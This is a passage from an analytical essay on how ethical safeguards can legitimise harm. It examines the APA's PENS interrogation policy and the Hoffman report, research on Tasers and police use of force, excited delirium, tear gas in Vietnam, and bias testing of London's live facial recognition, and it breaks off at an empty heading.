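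The task force let psychologists see a prisoner's medical records as long as they did not use them to harm him. Banks argued that psychologists needed the records to know, for example, that a prisoner was diabetic before an interrogator rewarded him with a candy bar. But the records might also reveal what the prisoner feared, so the psychiatrist and law professor Gregg Bloche unsuccessfully urged Behnke to forbid access altogether.

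### The psychologist as safety monitor

Banks and Behnke defended the policy mainly on safety grounds. They said that people with complete control over others tend to use more and more of that power, a tendency psychologists call behavioral drift, and that a trained observer could notice and stop it. SERE courses employed such observers because even instructors pretending to be captors could go too far.

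Hoffman and colleagues accepted that psychologists might be among the best people for this job, but objected that the task force had also asked psychologists to help make interrogations effective. A psychologist would have to restrain an interrogator while working with him to get information, under intense pressure to prevent an attack and without clear rules to cite. In a SERE course, nobody's safety depends on what the trainee reveals, so the observer has no comparable reason to let the session continue. Hoffman and colleagues called the combined role "either naïve or intentionally disingenuous", though they accepted that a confident psychologist might manage it in some cases.

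The task force could have limited psychologists to monitoring, or to advice on building rapport with prisoners. Michael Gelles, a military member of the task force and a psychologist for Navy criminal investigators, objected that psychologists limited to monitoring could no longer advise on national security interrogations as they did on ordinary criminal ones. His objection was reasonable, but it rested on psychologists' usefulness to interrogators, while the public case for involving them emphasised the protection of prisoners.

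### What the Defense Department did with the approval

The department wanted the report quickly. On 30 June a member of the association's staff told colleagues that an assistant to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld would be waiting by the fax machine for it. Banks told Behnke that the Army Surgeon General would soon face questions from the Senate and that the association's support would "mean a lot".

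The association's leaders were also in a hurry. Its president, Ron Levant, told the board that psychology was getting "pretty well trashed in the media". The association's elected Council of Representatives normally had the power to adopt policy, but by 1 July the board members had agreed by email to declare an emergency and adopt the report as policy themselves. The association published the report on 5 July. Two days later the *New York Times* printed a letter that Behnke had drafted and Levant had signed, which described the report's contents as "strict ethical guidelines".

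The Army adopted a policy on the consultation teams in October 2006, taking nearly all of it from the draft by Banks and Dunivin. The 2013 version still contained the full PENS report. The military could therefore cite an outside profession's endorsement of a standard that military psychologists had supplied. The Justice Department's reliance on the CIA's doctors was circular in a similar way.

The PENS approval could not have led the Defense Department to authorise harsh methods in the first place, because the department had first authorised them at least two years earlier. At most, the approval helped the department to keep using psychologists, and perhaps some of the methods.

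### What the psychiatrists and physicians decided

In October 2005 Levant visited Guantánamo with Steven Sharfstein, the president of the American Psychiatric Association, and both talked to military officials afterwards. Sharfstein recalled in Psychiatric News' *Report Details Psychology Association's Role In Interrogation* that Levant said psychologists could take part directly in interrogations as long as there was no torture. Sharfstein told the officials that taking part was ethically problematic for physicians. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association prohibited their members from taking part in military interrogations, according to Common Dreams' *Torture, Impunity and the American Psychological Association* (2015).

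In June 2006 the Defense Department issued a rule giving psychologists priority over physicians as behavioral science consultants. Physicians, including psychiatrists, could serve only if no qualified psychologist was available and an assistant secretary approved. William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary who issued the rule, told reporters that the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the department's thinking, and noted that the psychiatrists had not given the same support.

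Few officials have said as plainly as Winkenwerder that a professional body's approval affected their decision, but the approval may have had less effect than his remark implies. Psychologists already led the work at Guantánamo, and Banks had been drafting a policy for them since about 2004, before any of the associations had ruled. The 2006 rule shows the department's preference but not how many people of each profession it used. Behnke, who taught ethics on the military's interrogation course from 2006, occasionally had psychiatrists in his classes.

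The psychiatrists' refusal seems mainly to have changed which profession advised the interrogators. Because psychologists were willing to do the work, it is unclear what would have happened if they had refused too. Hoffman and colleagues thought a joint stand might have pressured the government to accept stricter rules, but that the department might instead have simply employed fewer psychologists.

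### Complaints and votes

The PENS guidelines also made it easier to protect members from discipline. The association's ethics office rarely did more than read the papers the two sides submitted. In 2005 it received a complaint against Mitchell, based on press reports about his part in harsh interrogations. Staff found three members named James Mitchell but did not check whether any of them was the man in the reports. One was, and he resigned from the association nine months later with the complaint still pending.

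Complaints in 2007 and 2008 accused John Leso, an Army major, of setting up interrogation procedures as a consultation team psychologist and presiding over abusive sessions. The ethics office waited while a state licensing board considered the matter, and kept its own preliminary inquiry open for six years. It never questioned Banks, Dunivin or James, who had close ties to the association. When the office's deputy director recommended closing the case, she wrote that sleep deprivation, isolation and withholding food might not be cruel or degrading in themselves. The association publicly called its rules strict, but its staff relied on their vagueness to dismiss complaints.

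Many psychologists tried to change the policy through the Council of Representatives. Behnke offered to help the sponsors of critical resolutions draft them, then worked with Banks on language that the military could accept. The Council passed new restrictions in 2006 and 2007, but the investigators concluded that Behnke's efforts had made them much milder.

In 2008 the critics used a petition to put the question to the members, a majority of whom voted that psychologists may not work in places that hold people in violation of international law or the US Constitution. In February 2009, after the Council considered how to implement the ban, James told other military psychologists that it would have no practical effect. The resolution's title now contained the word "unlawful", and the Defense Department had just reported that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions. On that reading,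 the department itself would decide whether the ban applied at Guantánamo.

### Where the investigators found collusion

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that Behnke and other association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials, at least to keep the association's ethics policy no stricter than the department's officials wanted. The cooperation continued for years after PENS. Behnke regularly sent Banks drafts of the association's statements for approval, and once told him that "discretion about prior review is essential". The association's board did not know that Behnke was teaching on the military's course, or that the Defense Department was paying for it.

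The association's main motive was to please the Department of Defense, which employed many psychologists and had given the profession large grants and contracts. The investigators found no particular contract behind the decision. In the 1990s the department had also run a programme that trained psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs, and the association wanted more psychologists to be able to prescribe. Association officials also wanted good publicity and did not want to restrict a growing area of work.

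The investigators did not find that the officials intended to support torture. They found no proof that the officials knew abuse was continuing in 2005, but the officials had strong reasons to suspect it and deliberately avoided asking. Soldz (2018), a psychologist and prominent critic of the association, thought in *Commentary on Cushman, “The Earthquake That Is the Hoffman Report”* that some of its leaders may have lied but that many had deceived themselves. Even if they had deceived themselves, their approval could still have reassured the military and the public.

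The investigators reached a different conclusion about the CIA, finding no evidence that it had influenced the task force. The association's staff had organised conferences with the agency on subjects such as detecting deception, and Mitchell attended some of them, but the staff's main contact at the CIA retired two months before PENS met. Physicians for Human Rights' *Preliminary Statement on the Hoffman Report* describes collusion with the CIA "to a lesser extent", and Psychiatric News also names the CIA as a party to the collusion. Both go further than the investigators did on the ethics policy.

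Critics had also been suspicious of an earlier change to the ethics code. From 2002 the code let psychologists follow a law or military order that conflicted with their ethical duties, if they had tried and failed to resolve the conflict. Opponents called this a "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi defendants who said they had acted under orders. The investigators found that a committee had proposed the change in October 2000, mainly to help psychologists who received court orders for patients' records. But the change left a loophole for psychologists who advised interrogators, and Behnke helped keep it open until the association amended the rule in 2010.

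Some critics also believed that the association meant to strengthen the government's legal defence, since the Justice Department had told interrogators that consulting experts could help show they did not intend severe pain. The investigators found no evidence that the association's officials had thought about this, and they could not tell whether anyone in the government had.

After the report came out in July 2015, Nadine Kaslow, who chaired the committee overseeing the review, said the association had not intended to enable abusive interrogations "but that may have been the result" (UPI, 2015). The association dismissed Behnke, and its chief executive retired.

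### The replies to the report

Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman published a long rebuttal in October 2015. They said the investigators had left out the "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines that already governed interrogations at Guantánamo when PENS met. If those guidelines did forbid abuse, an ethics policy that merely matched them would have done little damage. The four also accused the investigators of guessing at motives. The Society for Military Psychology, the association's own division for military psychologists, included the rebuttal in its document collection, *The Hoffman Report*. The society's task force also questioned the accuracy and completeness of the investigators' report.

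The point about the guidelines is the most important one, but Banks's statements weaken it. At the PENS meeting, and again when the investigators interviewed him ten years later, he was unwilling to say that stress positions or sleep deprivation were forbidden. Two long-standing critics of the association replied in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Attacks on Hoffman Report from Military Psychologists Obfuscate Detainee Abuse* that the rebuttals avoided the main finding about senior officials on both sides. Even if the military's rules were strict, they would not explain why Behnke hid his cooperation with Banks.

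In *Independent Review Report*, a letter to the association's committee, Hoffman said he had made some corrections after receiving comments. In 2016 the association rehired him to examine whether the military guidelines were relevant, along with the division's other questions. Former chairs of the association's ethics committee objected that he would have a conflict of interest, a fair concern, since he would be reviewing his own work.

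Banks, Dunivin and James also sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation. An Ohio judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the plaintiffs filed again in Washington in late August 2017 (The Psychology Times, *"Hoffman Report" Defamation Suit Continues in Washington, DC*, 2018). The Washington trial court dismissed it under a local law against lawsuits meant to silence public criticism. In 2023 three appeal judges ruled that the city's council had exceeded its powers by limiting the gathering of evidence in such cases, but the full court set that decision aside. On 13 November 2025 the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025). The ruling concerned the council's powers and did not settle whether the report was accurate.

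### The ban of 2015

On 7 August 2015, a month after the report came out, the association's Council voted 157 to 1 to prohibit psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. The association then asked for comments on a change to its ethics code that would make the ban enforceable. Without that change, a psychologist who ignored the ban might have faced little risk of discipline from the ethics office.

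According to the Society for Military Psychology, the ban also stopped psychologists from serving detainees at places such as Guantánamo. If so, it could end detainees' psychological care as well as psychologists' advice to their interrogators. In January 2016 the Defense Department wrote to ask the association to consider several points about the ban. The department evidently still cared about the association's position, but the ban came too late to show what a refusal in 2005 would have done.

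The society argued that the ban kept psychologists out of work that could reduce threats to the country and its allies, and that the policy rested on a flawed report. It wanted the association to correct its course. In April 2019 the society's leaders wrote to the association's board again, asking for substantive answers to their objections and a plan for reconciliation.

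## Less-lethal weapons and how often force is used

Engineers can also build a safeguard into a weapon. Less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers and rubber bullets, incapacitate people with a lower risk of death than firearms. A Taser fires two darts on wires up to 30 feet long, and its current makes the target's muscles contract, often causing a fall. An officer can also press it against someone's body to cause pain. Several large American police departments have bought more Tasers, arguing that officers would shoot fewer people.

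If officers use the Taser on people they would otherwise have shot, it substitutes for the gun. But they may also use it on people they would otherwise have talked to, waited for or taken hold of, which adds to the use of force. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, explain how one weapon can have both effects. In their model, an officer making an arrest weighs the time each option takes, the risk of injury to herself and the suspect, and the risk that her superiors will punish her. Without a Taser, she talks to a suspect who barely resists, grapples with one who resists more, and draws a gun on one who resists violently. The Taser may be safer for her than grappling, less likely than a gun to kill someone, and quicker than talking.

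In the total-harm formula, using a Taser instead of a gun lowers the harm per use, while using one instead of talking raises the number of uses. Using one instead of a wrestling hold doesn't change the number of uses, but it could make each use more or less harmful.

### Rappert's argument

In *Non-lethal Weapons as Legitimising Forces?*, Rappert (2003) examined the hope that less-lethal weapons would make the use of force more legitimate by reducing injuries. He argued that police forces and manufacturers who describe a weapon as humane are also trying to establish their own credibility. In *Moralizing Violence*, an earlier draft paper on electric-shock weapons, he wrote that the weapons promise "a substantiation of the relatively benign intent" of their users. The CIA's lawyers reasoned similarly when they treated the presence of doctors as a sign that interrogators did not intend to cause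 severe pain.

Rappert gives the example of a shotgun round that knocks people down without penetrating the body. Its inventor said that a person who fired it first could say "I've given it every chance" and that the next round would be lethal. Firing the milder round first thus helps to justify firing the lethal one. Police forces can also find it harder to turn down a weapon if it is safer. Kel Glare, a former police chief in the Australian state of Victoria, warned that police could be sued if they killed someone whom a Taser could have stopped. His company reportedly held distribution rights for the Taser.

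Rappert's main objection is that outsiders can rarely check whether the weapon limits harm in practice. Whether it does depends on sound medical tests, good training, officers following the rules about when to fire, and somebody investigating complaints. Most of the evidence comes from police forces and manufacturers. Rappert, who worked with an Amnesty International group that campaigned against exports of such equipment, did not argue that the weapons always do more harm. In *Policing & the use of force* (2007), he was sceptical of claims that they reduce injuries but did not want to dismiss those claims completely.

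Other critics think the comparison with guns is misleading. In its *Introduction* to what it calls pain weapons, the campaign group Article 36 argues that police often use them where nobody would accept a firearm. Kaul and Cachelin (2024), in *Non-lethal weapons and the sensory repression of dissent in democracies*, make the same point about protests, and suggest that governments with a mild way to suppress dissent have less reason to look for alternatives. They quote the British Chief Commissioner of Delhi, who in 1930 wanted a weapon that would disperse crowds but "give no crown of martyrdom". Ryan, Warren and Bedford (2024), in *Recalibrating minimum force*, argue that Tasers have changed what police understand by minimum force. These are plausible accounts of how added use could happen, but they do not measure how often it does.

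### The London trial

The best-designed test took place in the City of London, the capital's business district, which has its own small police force. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, randomly chose which front-line shifts would include an officer with a Taser. According to the University of Cambridge, the trial ran from June 2016 to June 2017 and compared 400 shifts with a Taser to 400 without. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents.

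Officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without them. Their colleagues without Tasers on the same shifts used force 19% more often, and the rate across the whole police force was 23% higher. Officers were assaulted six times on Taser shifts and three times on the others. The researchers found no increase in injuries to suspects, and complaints fell from nine to five. They reported no result for firearms, which most British officers do not carry.

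Officers drew a Taser only nine times in the year and fired it twice, so almost all of the additional force was of other kinds, such as handcuffing, restraint or irritant spray. Ariel attributes the increase to the "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. On this account, suspects became more hostile and officers responded. He thinks the lack of extra injuries and complaints suggests that the police did not start the escalation, but the trial does not show who acted first, and officers could have become more assertive without hurting anyone badly enough to cause a complaint.

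The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected in PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* that the force had fewer than 700 officers and an unusual job. That is a good reason not to assume the 48% would hold in other cities. The assault figures are also so small that a few chance events could have produced the difference. Controllers may have sent the officer with the Taser to the more dangerous calls, which would inflate the 48%. The 23% figure is less vulnerable to this because it compares all the officers on one kind of shift with all those on the other.

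The researchers recommended more training and keeping the Taser out of sight. David Lawes, a co-author and a chief superintendent in the force, still considered Tasers a sensible response to terrorism and violent crime. He said the force was looking into a different holster or position for the weapon.

### Tasers in Chicago

More data come from Chicago, although without random assignment. Until March 2010, the city's police department gave Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. It then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger obtained 36,112 reports of force from 2005 to 2015 and compared the change among patrol officers with the change among sergeants, who had carried Tasers throughout.

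The department already allowed its officers to use force, so the chance of authorisation in the total-harm formula is 1 for every period. The number of uses is the number of force incidents, and the harm per use is the share of those incidents in which a member of the public was injured. The figures below are monthly averages for patrol officers. All except the injury share are per 100 officers.

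| Period | Force incidents | Share injuring the public | Incidents injuring the public | Incidents injuring officers | Taser incidents | Firearm incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2005 to Feb 2010 | 2.59 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Mar 2010 to Aug 2012 | 3.12 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2015 | 2.63 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

After patrol officers received Tasers, force incidents rose by 20%, and the share that injured a member of the public barely changed. The number of incidents that injured a member of the public therefore rose by about 15%. Injuries to officers fell by 7%. In the last period, use of force returned almost to its old level, and injuries to both groups were lower than at the start.

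Because other things changed in Chicago over those years, Ba and Grogger used the sergeants as a comparison. They estimated that Tasers increased patrol officers' use of force by just over 10% in the first period, but the result was only marginally significant. Officers were less likely to get hurt in each incident. They found no significant effect on injuries to the public or on the use of firearms.

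The estimated effect of Tasers in the last period was a reduction of about 14% in total force. That reduction is relative to sergeants, whose rate had risen from 1.62 incidents to 2.03, while patrol officers were using force about as often as they had before they received Tasers. The Tasers caused the reduction only if patrol officers would otherwise have followed the same trend as sergeants. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010, which makes this assumption reasonable but does not prove that it held later.

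Officers' choice of weapon may also explain why the public benefited less than the police. In the Chicago reports, officers were injured in 16.5% of Taser incidents and members of the public in 36.9%. For the department's intermediate category, which includes pepper spray and dogs, the figures were 26% and 22.3%. For punches, kicks and batons, they were 53.6% and 41%. Officers therefore have a reason to prefer the Taser to both milder and harsher force, but the people they arrest may be better off only if it replaces the harsher kind. These comparisons are rough because officers use different weapons in different situations.

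The result also depends on what counts as an injury. The Chicago figures generally seem to leave out small dart wounds. Ba and Grogger cite a study from elsewhere in which 81% of Taser uses injured the suspect when dart wounds were counted, and 32% when they were not. If the 81% rate applied to Chicago's Taser incidents, total harm to the public would have risen by almost half in the first period and would still have been about 11% above its starting level in the last. This is only an illustration, and it counts a puncture the same as a broken bone. The Chicago data do not record how severe injuries were, and neither measure includes the pain of the shock.

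### Other evidence on injuries and deaths

Most earlier studies found that Tasers made each use of force safer. The National Institute of Justice's *Less Lethal Technology Conducted Energy Devices* summarises a comparison of seven American police agencies that adopted Tasers with six that did not. In the seven agencies, the share of officers who needed medical attention after a use of force fell from 13% to 8%, and the share of suspects who needed it fell from 55% to 40%. The institute reports reductions of 70% and 40%, larger than the 38% and 27% implied by the raw figures, possibly because the study adjusted for differences between incidents and agencies. According to Ba and Grogger, the same comparison found no significant effect on firearm use, but it included only about 100 firearm incidents.

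Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues (2009), in *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons*, studied real police encounters and found that more than 99% of the people shocked had no significant injuries. Two died in custody, and medical examiners did not blame the weapon for either death. The study, which the US government supported, is good evidence that a Taser shock seldom causes serious injury, but it does not measure how many of those people officers would have left alone if they had not had a Taser.

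Injury rates vary widely even when the weapons stay the same. In *Police Use of Force, Tasers and Other Less-Lethal Weapons*, Alpert, Smith and colleagues (2011) found that when police used force, injury rates ranged from 17 to 64% for citizens and from 10 to 20% for officers. One police force could therefore look much safer or more dangerous than another because of how it defines and records injuries.

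Few researchers have counted all uses of force. Ba and Grogger found two earlier studies that did, with mixed results. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 force incidents in 2005, before it had Tasers, and 469 in 2007. Incidents also rose sharply in Orlando but fell in Austin, where it was unclear whether the records counted incidents or officers. None of these before-and-after counts can separate the Taser's effect from other causes, such as rising crime.

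Recent work has not settled how less-lethal weapons affect how often police use force. The American Institutes for Research's *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025) describes the evidence for particular reforms of police force as scant. *Policing with (and without) Tasers* (2026) compares officers who are and are not authorised to carry Tasers in England and Wales, where Taser use has expanded, but it relies on a 2019 survey and deals with officers' roles, experiences and attitudes. The University of South Wales' *The truth about Tasers* reports more than 3,000 uses of Tasers on people aged 11 to 17 in England and Wales between 2022 and 2023, of which only 88 involved firing the weapon. Counting only firings would miss nearly all of these cases, even though having a Taser pointed at them is frightening for children and may also have prevented a fight.

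### Medical claims of safety

Manufacturers and police forces have relied on doctors to show that less-lethal weapons are safe. In 2000 TASER International (now Axon) commissioned two hospital consultants, Anthony Bleetman and Richard Steyn, to review its new Advanced Taser before a British police force tried it. Their review mentioned experiments on pigs which suggested that stun guns could disturb the heart, especially in people with pacemakers. But a consultant to the company had told the two doctors that he could not reproduce the results, and they concluded that the risk was "quite small". Bleetman told Rappert in an interview that he was not an expert on the subject and had been unable to prove the critics' claims.

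The reviewers openly acknowledged their uncertainty over the pacemaker debate but resolved it in the company's favour. They also advised that the media portrayal of the weapons "needs to be handled very carefully", which is advice about public acceptance more than medicine.

*Funding source and author affiliation in TASER research* (Azadani, Tseng and colleagues, 2011) reviewed human and animal studies published up to September 2010. Two reviewers who did not know the hypothesis graded each study's conclusion. According to an article on HMP Global Learning Network, a medical website, 96% of the studies with an author affiliated with TASER International concluded that the device was either not harmful or unlikely to be harmful, compared with 55% of the studies without such an author.

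This association does not prove that the company's money changed any findings, because the company may have supported researchers who already thought the weapon was safe or whose experiments were unlikely to reveal a danger. More than half of the unaffiliated studies were also reassuring. But a police chief who read mainly company-affiliated research would have overestimated how much experts agreed. Many experiments also used healthy volunteers, whose results are a poor guide to the risk for someone who is ill, intoxicated or exhausted from a struggle.

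The HMP article also describes an earlier study in which sudden deaths in custody rose after police forces adopted Tasers, then returned to their former level after the first full year. Injuries to officers did not fall. Early overuse of the weapons could explain the temporary rise, but so could other changes at the time.

### Excited delirium

Rappert describes an early dispute over whether Tasers were responsible for the deaths of 16 people who had been shocked with them in Los Angeles. Two pathologists attributed the deaths they studied to drug overdoses or other injuries. Terence Allen, who had performed one of the autopsies, replied that drugs or heart disease might have made the shock more dangerous. He recalled that six senior law enforcement officials attended the autopsy and tried to persuade him that the man had drowned in a few inches of water.

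Some medical examiners attributed deaths in custody to excited delirium, a supposed condition of extreme agitation that could end in sudden death. In 2009 the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) published a white paper endorsing the diagnosis. Research cited in ACEP Now (2024), the college's magazine, found that excited delirium was given as the cause of more than one in six deaths in police custody in Texas. In Florida, 62% of the deaths attributed to it involved police use of force. These figures cover all kinds of force and do not show how many of the people had been shocked with a Taser.

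A diagnosis of excited delirium could protect police after a death by placing the cause in the victim's own body. According to Scientific American's *Police Blame ‘Excited Delirium’ for Deaths in Custody*, the 2009 paper gave the idea much of its legitimacy. The doctors' endorsement became useful to institutions they did not control, though an emergency physician who wrote about agitated patients may have been thinking only of how to keep them alive.

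The National Association of Medical Examiners rejected excited delirium as a cause of death in 2023. On 12 October that year, ACEP (2023) withdrew its approval of the white paper and called it outdated, though it still recognised what it called hyperactive delirium with severe agitation. A doctor told Johnson, in *A doctors group calls its ‘excited delirium’ paper outdated*, that people could no longer cite ACEP's endorsement to support their case after a death under restraint. ACEP had also told its members not to use the term "excited delirium" in court testimony.

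In Ba and Grogger's model, an officer who expects less punishment has less reason to avoid force. The diagnosis might therefore have increased the use of force, but nobody seems to have measured whether officers thought about the diagnosis before using force. Its effect on investigations after a death is better documented.

### Tear gas in Vietnam

The use of tear gas in Vietnam shows that a less-lethal weapon can also make lethal weapons more effective. In March 1965 reporters revealed that South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas supplied by the United States. Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended it as the kind of gas police used in riots and a way to avoid killing civilians when enemy fighters were among them. That September a Marine commander used it to clear tunnels and bunkers where women and children were sheltering. The humane argument was a serious one in such cases, because grenades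 or flamethrowers would probably have killed many of the women and children.

Commanders soon had broader permission to use the gas, and the military used several thousand tonnes of it during the war. Soldiers pumped it into tunnels and dropped it from helicopters to drive people into the open, where gunfire or bombs could reach them. In early 1966 American forces dropped tear gas grenades on an area that B-52 bombers then attacked. The gas itself caused little lasting harm to most people, so a count of only its direct injuries would have left out the people it exposed to other weapons.

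American diplomats argued at the United Nations in 1966 that international law could not forbid using a gas in war for humanitarian purposes when governments used the same gas on their own citizens. The General Assembly disagreed in 1969. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, except to save lives in defensive situations such as rescuing downed pilots or controlling rioting prisoners.

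The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bars its members from using riot control agents "as a method of warfare" but allows them for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. Police may therefore use a gas on demonstrators that soldiers may not use on an enemy in battle. One reason for the stricter rule in war is that soldiers under attack may not be able to tell tear gas from a deadly gas and may retaliate with something worse. The rule also prevents an army from using gas to make people easier to kill. The United States still maintains that some of the defensive uses in Ford's order are not methods of warfare.

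### When the alternative is a gun

Defenders of less-lethal weapons can reply, with good reason, that some people are alive because an officer had something other than a gun. AIR reports that American police killed more than 1,200 people in 2024, 97% of them with firearms. If Tasers could prevent even one in twenty of those shootings, nearly 60 more people a year would live. By comparison, Ba and Grogger put the number of deaths following Taser shocks at more than 200 over many years, and the shocks did not necessarily cause those deaths.

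The most direct evidence that officers substitute Tasers for firearms comes from a training exercise that Ba and Grogger describe. Researchers gave Tasers to 32 officers and the usual weapons to 32 others. When the resistance became potentially lethal, 17 of the officers without Tasers used their firearms, compared with seven of those with Tasers. The difference was statistically significant, but the officers knew they were in no danger, and some might have chosen differently on the street.

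The Chicago results do not refute this. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), Ba and Grogger again found that gun use did not fall after patrol officers received Tasers. But firearm incidents are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Their 2018 estimate for the period after retraining was a reduction of about a third from the earlier rate, but the range of uncertainty included a small increase. A worthwhile reduction in shootings could therefore have gone undetected.

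An officer facing an armed attacker may also reasonably distrust a Taser. TASER International itself said its earlier devices had failed in 15 to 33% of cases, before it introduced a more powerful model that it called 99% effective. A Taser is most likely to replace a gun when officers have time and distance, for example with a suicidal person holding a knife. Sometimes they could also wait or keep talking, so the Taser may have saved a life or given an unnecessary shock, depending on what would have happened without it.

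### Rules on thresholds and reporting

Chicago's rules allowed officers to use a Taser on someone who actively resisted arrest, but a firearm only when an attacker was likely to cause serious injury or death. Many people fall between these two thresholds, so officers could use a Taser on them but could not lawfully shoot them. A department could prevent most of the added use of force by limiting Tasers to cases where an officer could lawfully shoot, but officers would then lose the chance to end a fight with a Taser before it became that dangerous. A ban on using Tasers against people who only disobey or refuse to move is easier to defend, because patience is most likely to work in those cases.

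Jails in Maricopa County, Arizona, started with a much looser rule that let officers use stun guns and pepper spray on prisoners who resisted only passively. Starting in 1994, a federally funded trial gave these weapons to every detention officer. The sheriff, Joe Arpaio, called them "more efficient and humane than heavy physical force". University researchers reported that officers used them in nearly half of all altercations, although nearly half of those uses were only threats or displays.

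The Justice Department sent consultants to the jails, and they found that officers often used force unnecessarily. One of them, Eugene Miller, thought the weapons were making up for a shortage of staff. The sheriff's office disputed his findings and said injuries were falling. In an October 1997 settlement, the jails agreed to restrict the weapons, have a committee review allegations of excessive force, and make it easier for prisoners to complain.

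Reporting rules affect whether changes in the use of force are visible. In Chicago, officers did not have to report minor force unless somebody was injured or claimed to be. If an officer fired a Taser instead of holding a suspect, recorded force could rise even though one kind of force had only replaced another. This may explain some of the apparent increase in 2010. A useful record would include each time an officer drew or fired the weapon, the resistance she faced, what she tried first and how badly anyone was hurt. The Advanced Taser had a chip that stored the time and date of each firing, which helps an investigator check how many times it was fired, but not why.

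Training may also affect how often officers use Tasers. Before Chicago's officers requalified in 2012, the manufacturer had added training material on risks to the heart and breathing and on officers' personal liability for excessive force. Taser use among patrol officers then fell by about half. The department introduced a new Taser model at the same time and retrained everyone, so Ba and Grogger could not isolate the effect of the training.

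Even a good reporting rule can produce misleading figures if officers stop following it. In Maricopa County, reported altercations fell suddenly in August 1995, when the federal investigation began. The university researchers could not tell whether officers were using less force or filling in fewer forms. Prisoners' grievances had not risen, and the researchers took this as evidence that officers were not abusing the weapons. But prisoners at the central intake jail had filed only one grievance between 1993 and 1996, despite many injuries and allegations. After the settlement, Arpaio boasted that he had not changed how his officers used force.

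## Privacy controls, bias tests and human review in surveillance

Surveillance rarely injures anyone directly, so its safeguards address other harms. An access log records who searched a database and when, which helps a police force catch an officer who looks up his former girlfriend. A bias test checks whether a tool makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. Human review requires a person to approve what a computer suggests. A force can adopt all of these safeguards and still watch people it has no good reason to watch. The safeguards may also make this surveillance harder to oppose, because the force can answer its critics' most specific complaints.

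### A system that passes every test

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as a research paper, makes the point that ethics work can make a harmful system more acceptable. An invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns elderly people into food. Its software searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, picks out those who look over 60 in photographs, and sends drones to fetch them. When focus groups dislike the plan, the company asks researchers for help, and they audit the software for fairness, accountability and transparency, a well-known set of standards for ethical algorithms.

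The researchers find that the software selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender and a smaller share of every other group. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rate for those white men stays the same and every other group's rises, so that all the rates lie between 41 and 57%. If the 30 groups were the same size, the fairer software would select more than five times as many people as the original.

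For accountability, the drone gives its victim ten seconds to object and reach a human operator, who can reverse the decision. After a killing, relatives have 30 days to appeal, and the company will supply a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone lists the variables that the software considered and the victim's score on each. Nobody asks whether the company should be killing people. Near the end, the researchers imagine a critic accusing them of "legitimising their actions with the stamp of scientific approval", but they continue with the project. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), applies the same satire to language models that developers adjust to suit many different sets of human values.

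The satire shows that a system can pass these tests and still be unacceptable, but not that audits help real systems win approval. Few real surveillance tools have a purpose as plainly wrong as the invented company's. Police facial recognition is harder to judge because it helps officers find people wanted for rape and kidnapping.

### What the London test measured

In live facial recognition, cameras film people in the street and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software gives each comparison a similarity score between zero and one. If the score reaches a set threshold, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people on the list but also produces more false alerts.

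The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test their facial recognition software. Mansfield (2023) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. In July and August 2022, about 400 volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff, which gave the software about 4,000 chances to recognise them. The laboratory later replayed the video against a list of 178,000 other faces to see how often the software matched a volunteer to a stranger. Because the police used much shorter watchlists, the laboratory also estimated how often this would happen with a list of 10,000.

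| Threshold | Volunteers recognised when on the list | False alerts, 178,000 faces | Expected false alerts, 10,000 faces | Black volunteers falsely matched | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 22 | 8 | 3 |

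At a threshold of 0.56, two thirds of the volunteers whom the software falsely matched were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the passes. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at 0.60 or above, and recommended that the police stay in that range where they could. He later told members of Parliament that the system showed bias against Black people at "low and easy thresholds" but that he believed the police did not use those settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

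The result at 0.60 is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. When the face-detection settings were adjusted to find more faces, the software falsely matched seven volunteers at that threshold, all of them Black or Asian. In Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*, an academic who had led an independent review said the test did not support claims of bias-free operation. White volunteers made 45% of the passes. If errors fell on people at random, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that none of the seven was white. This rough calculation relies on very few people and groups Black and Asian volunteers together, but it suggests the test was too small to rule out bias at 0.60.

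The laboratory left police officers out of the test, so it did not measure how well they judged the alerts. It also did not study whom the police should put on a watchlist, where they should place the cameras, or whether they should scan crowds at all, which are questions a measurement institute could not answer.

### How the police used the result

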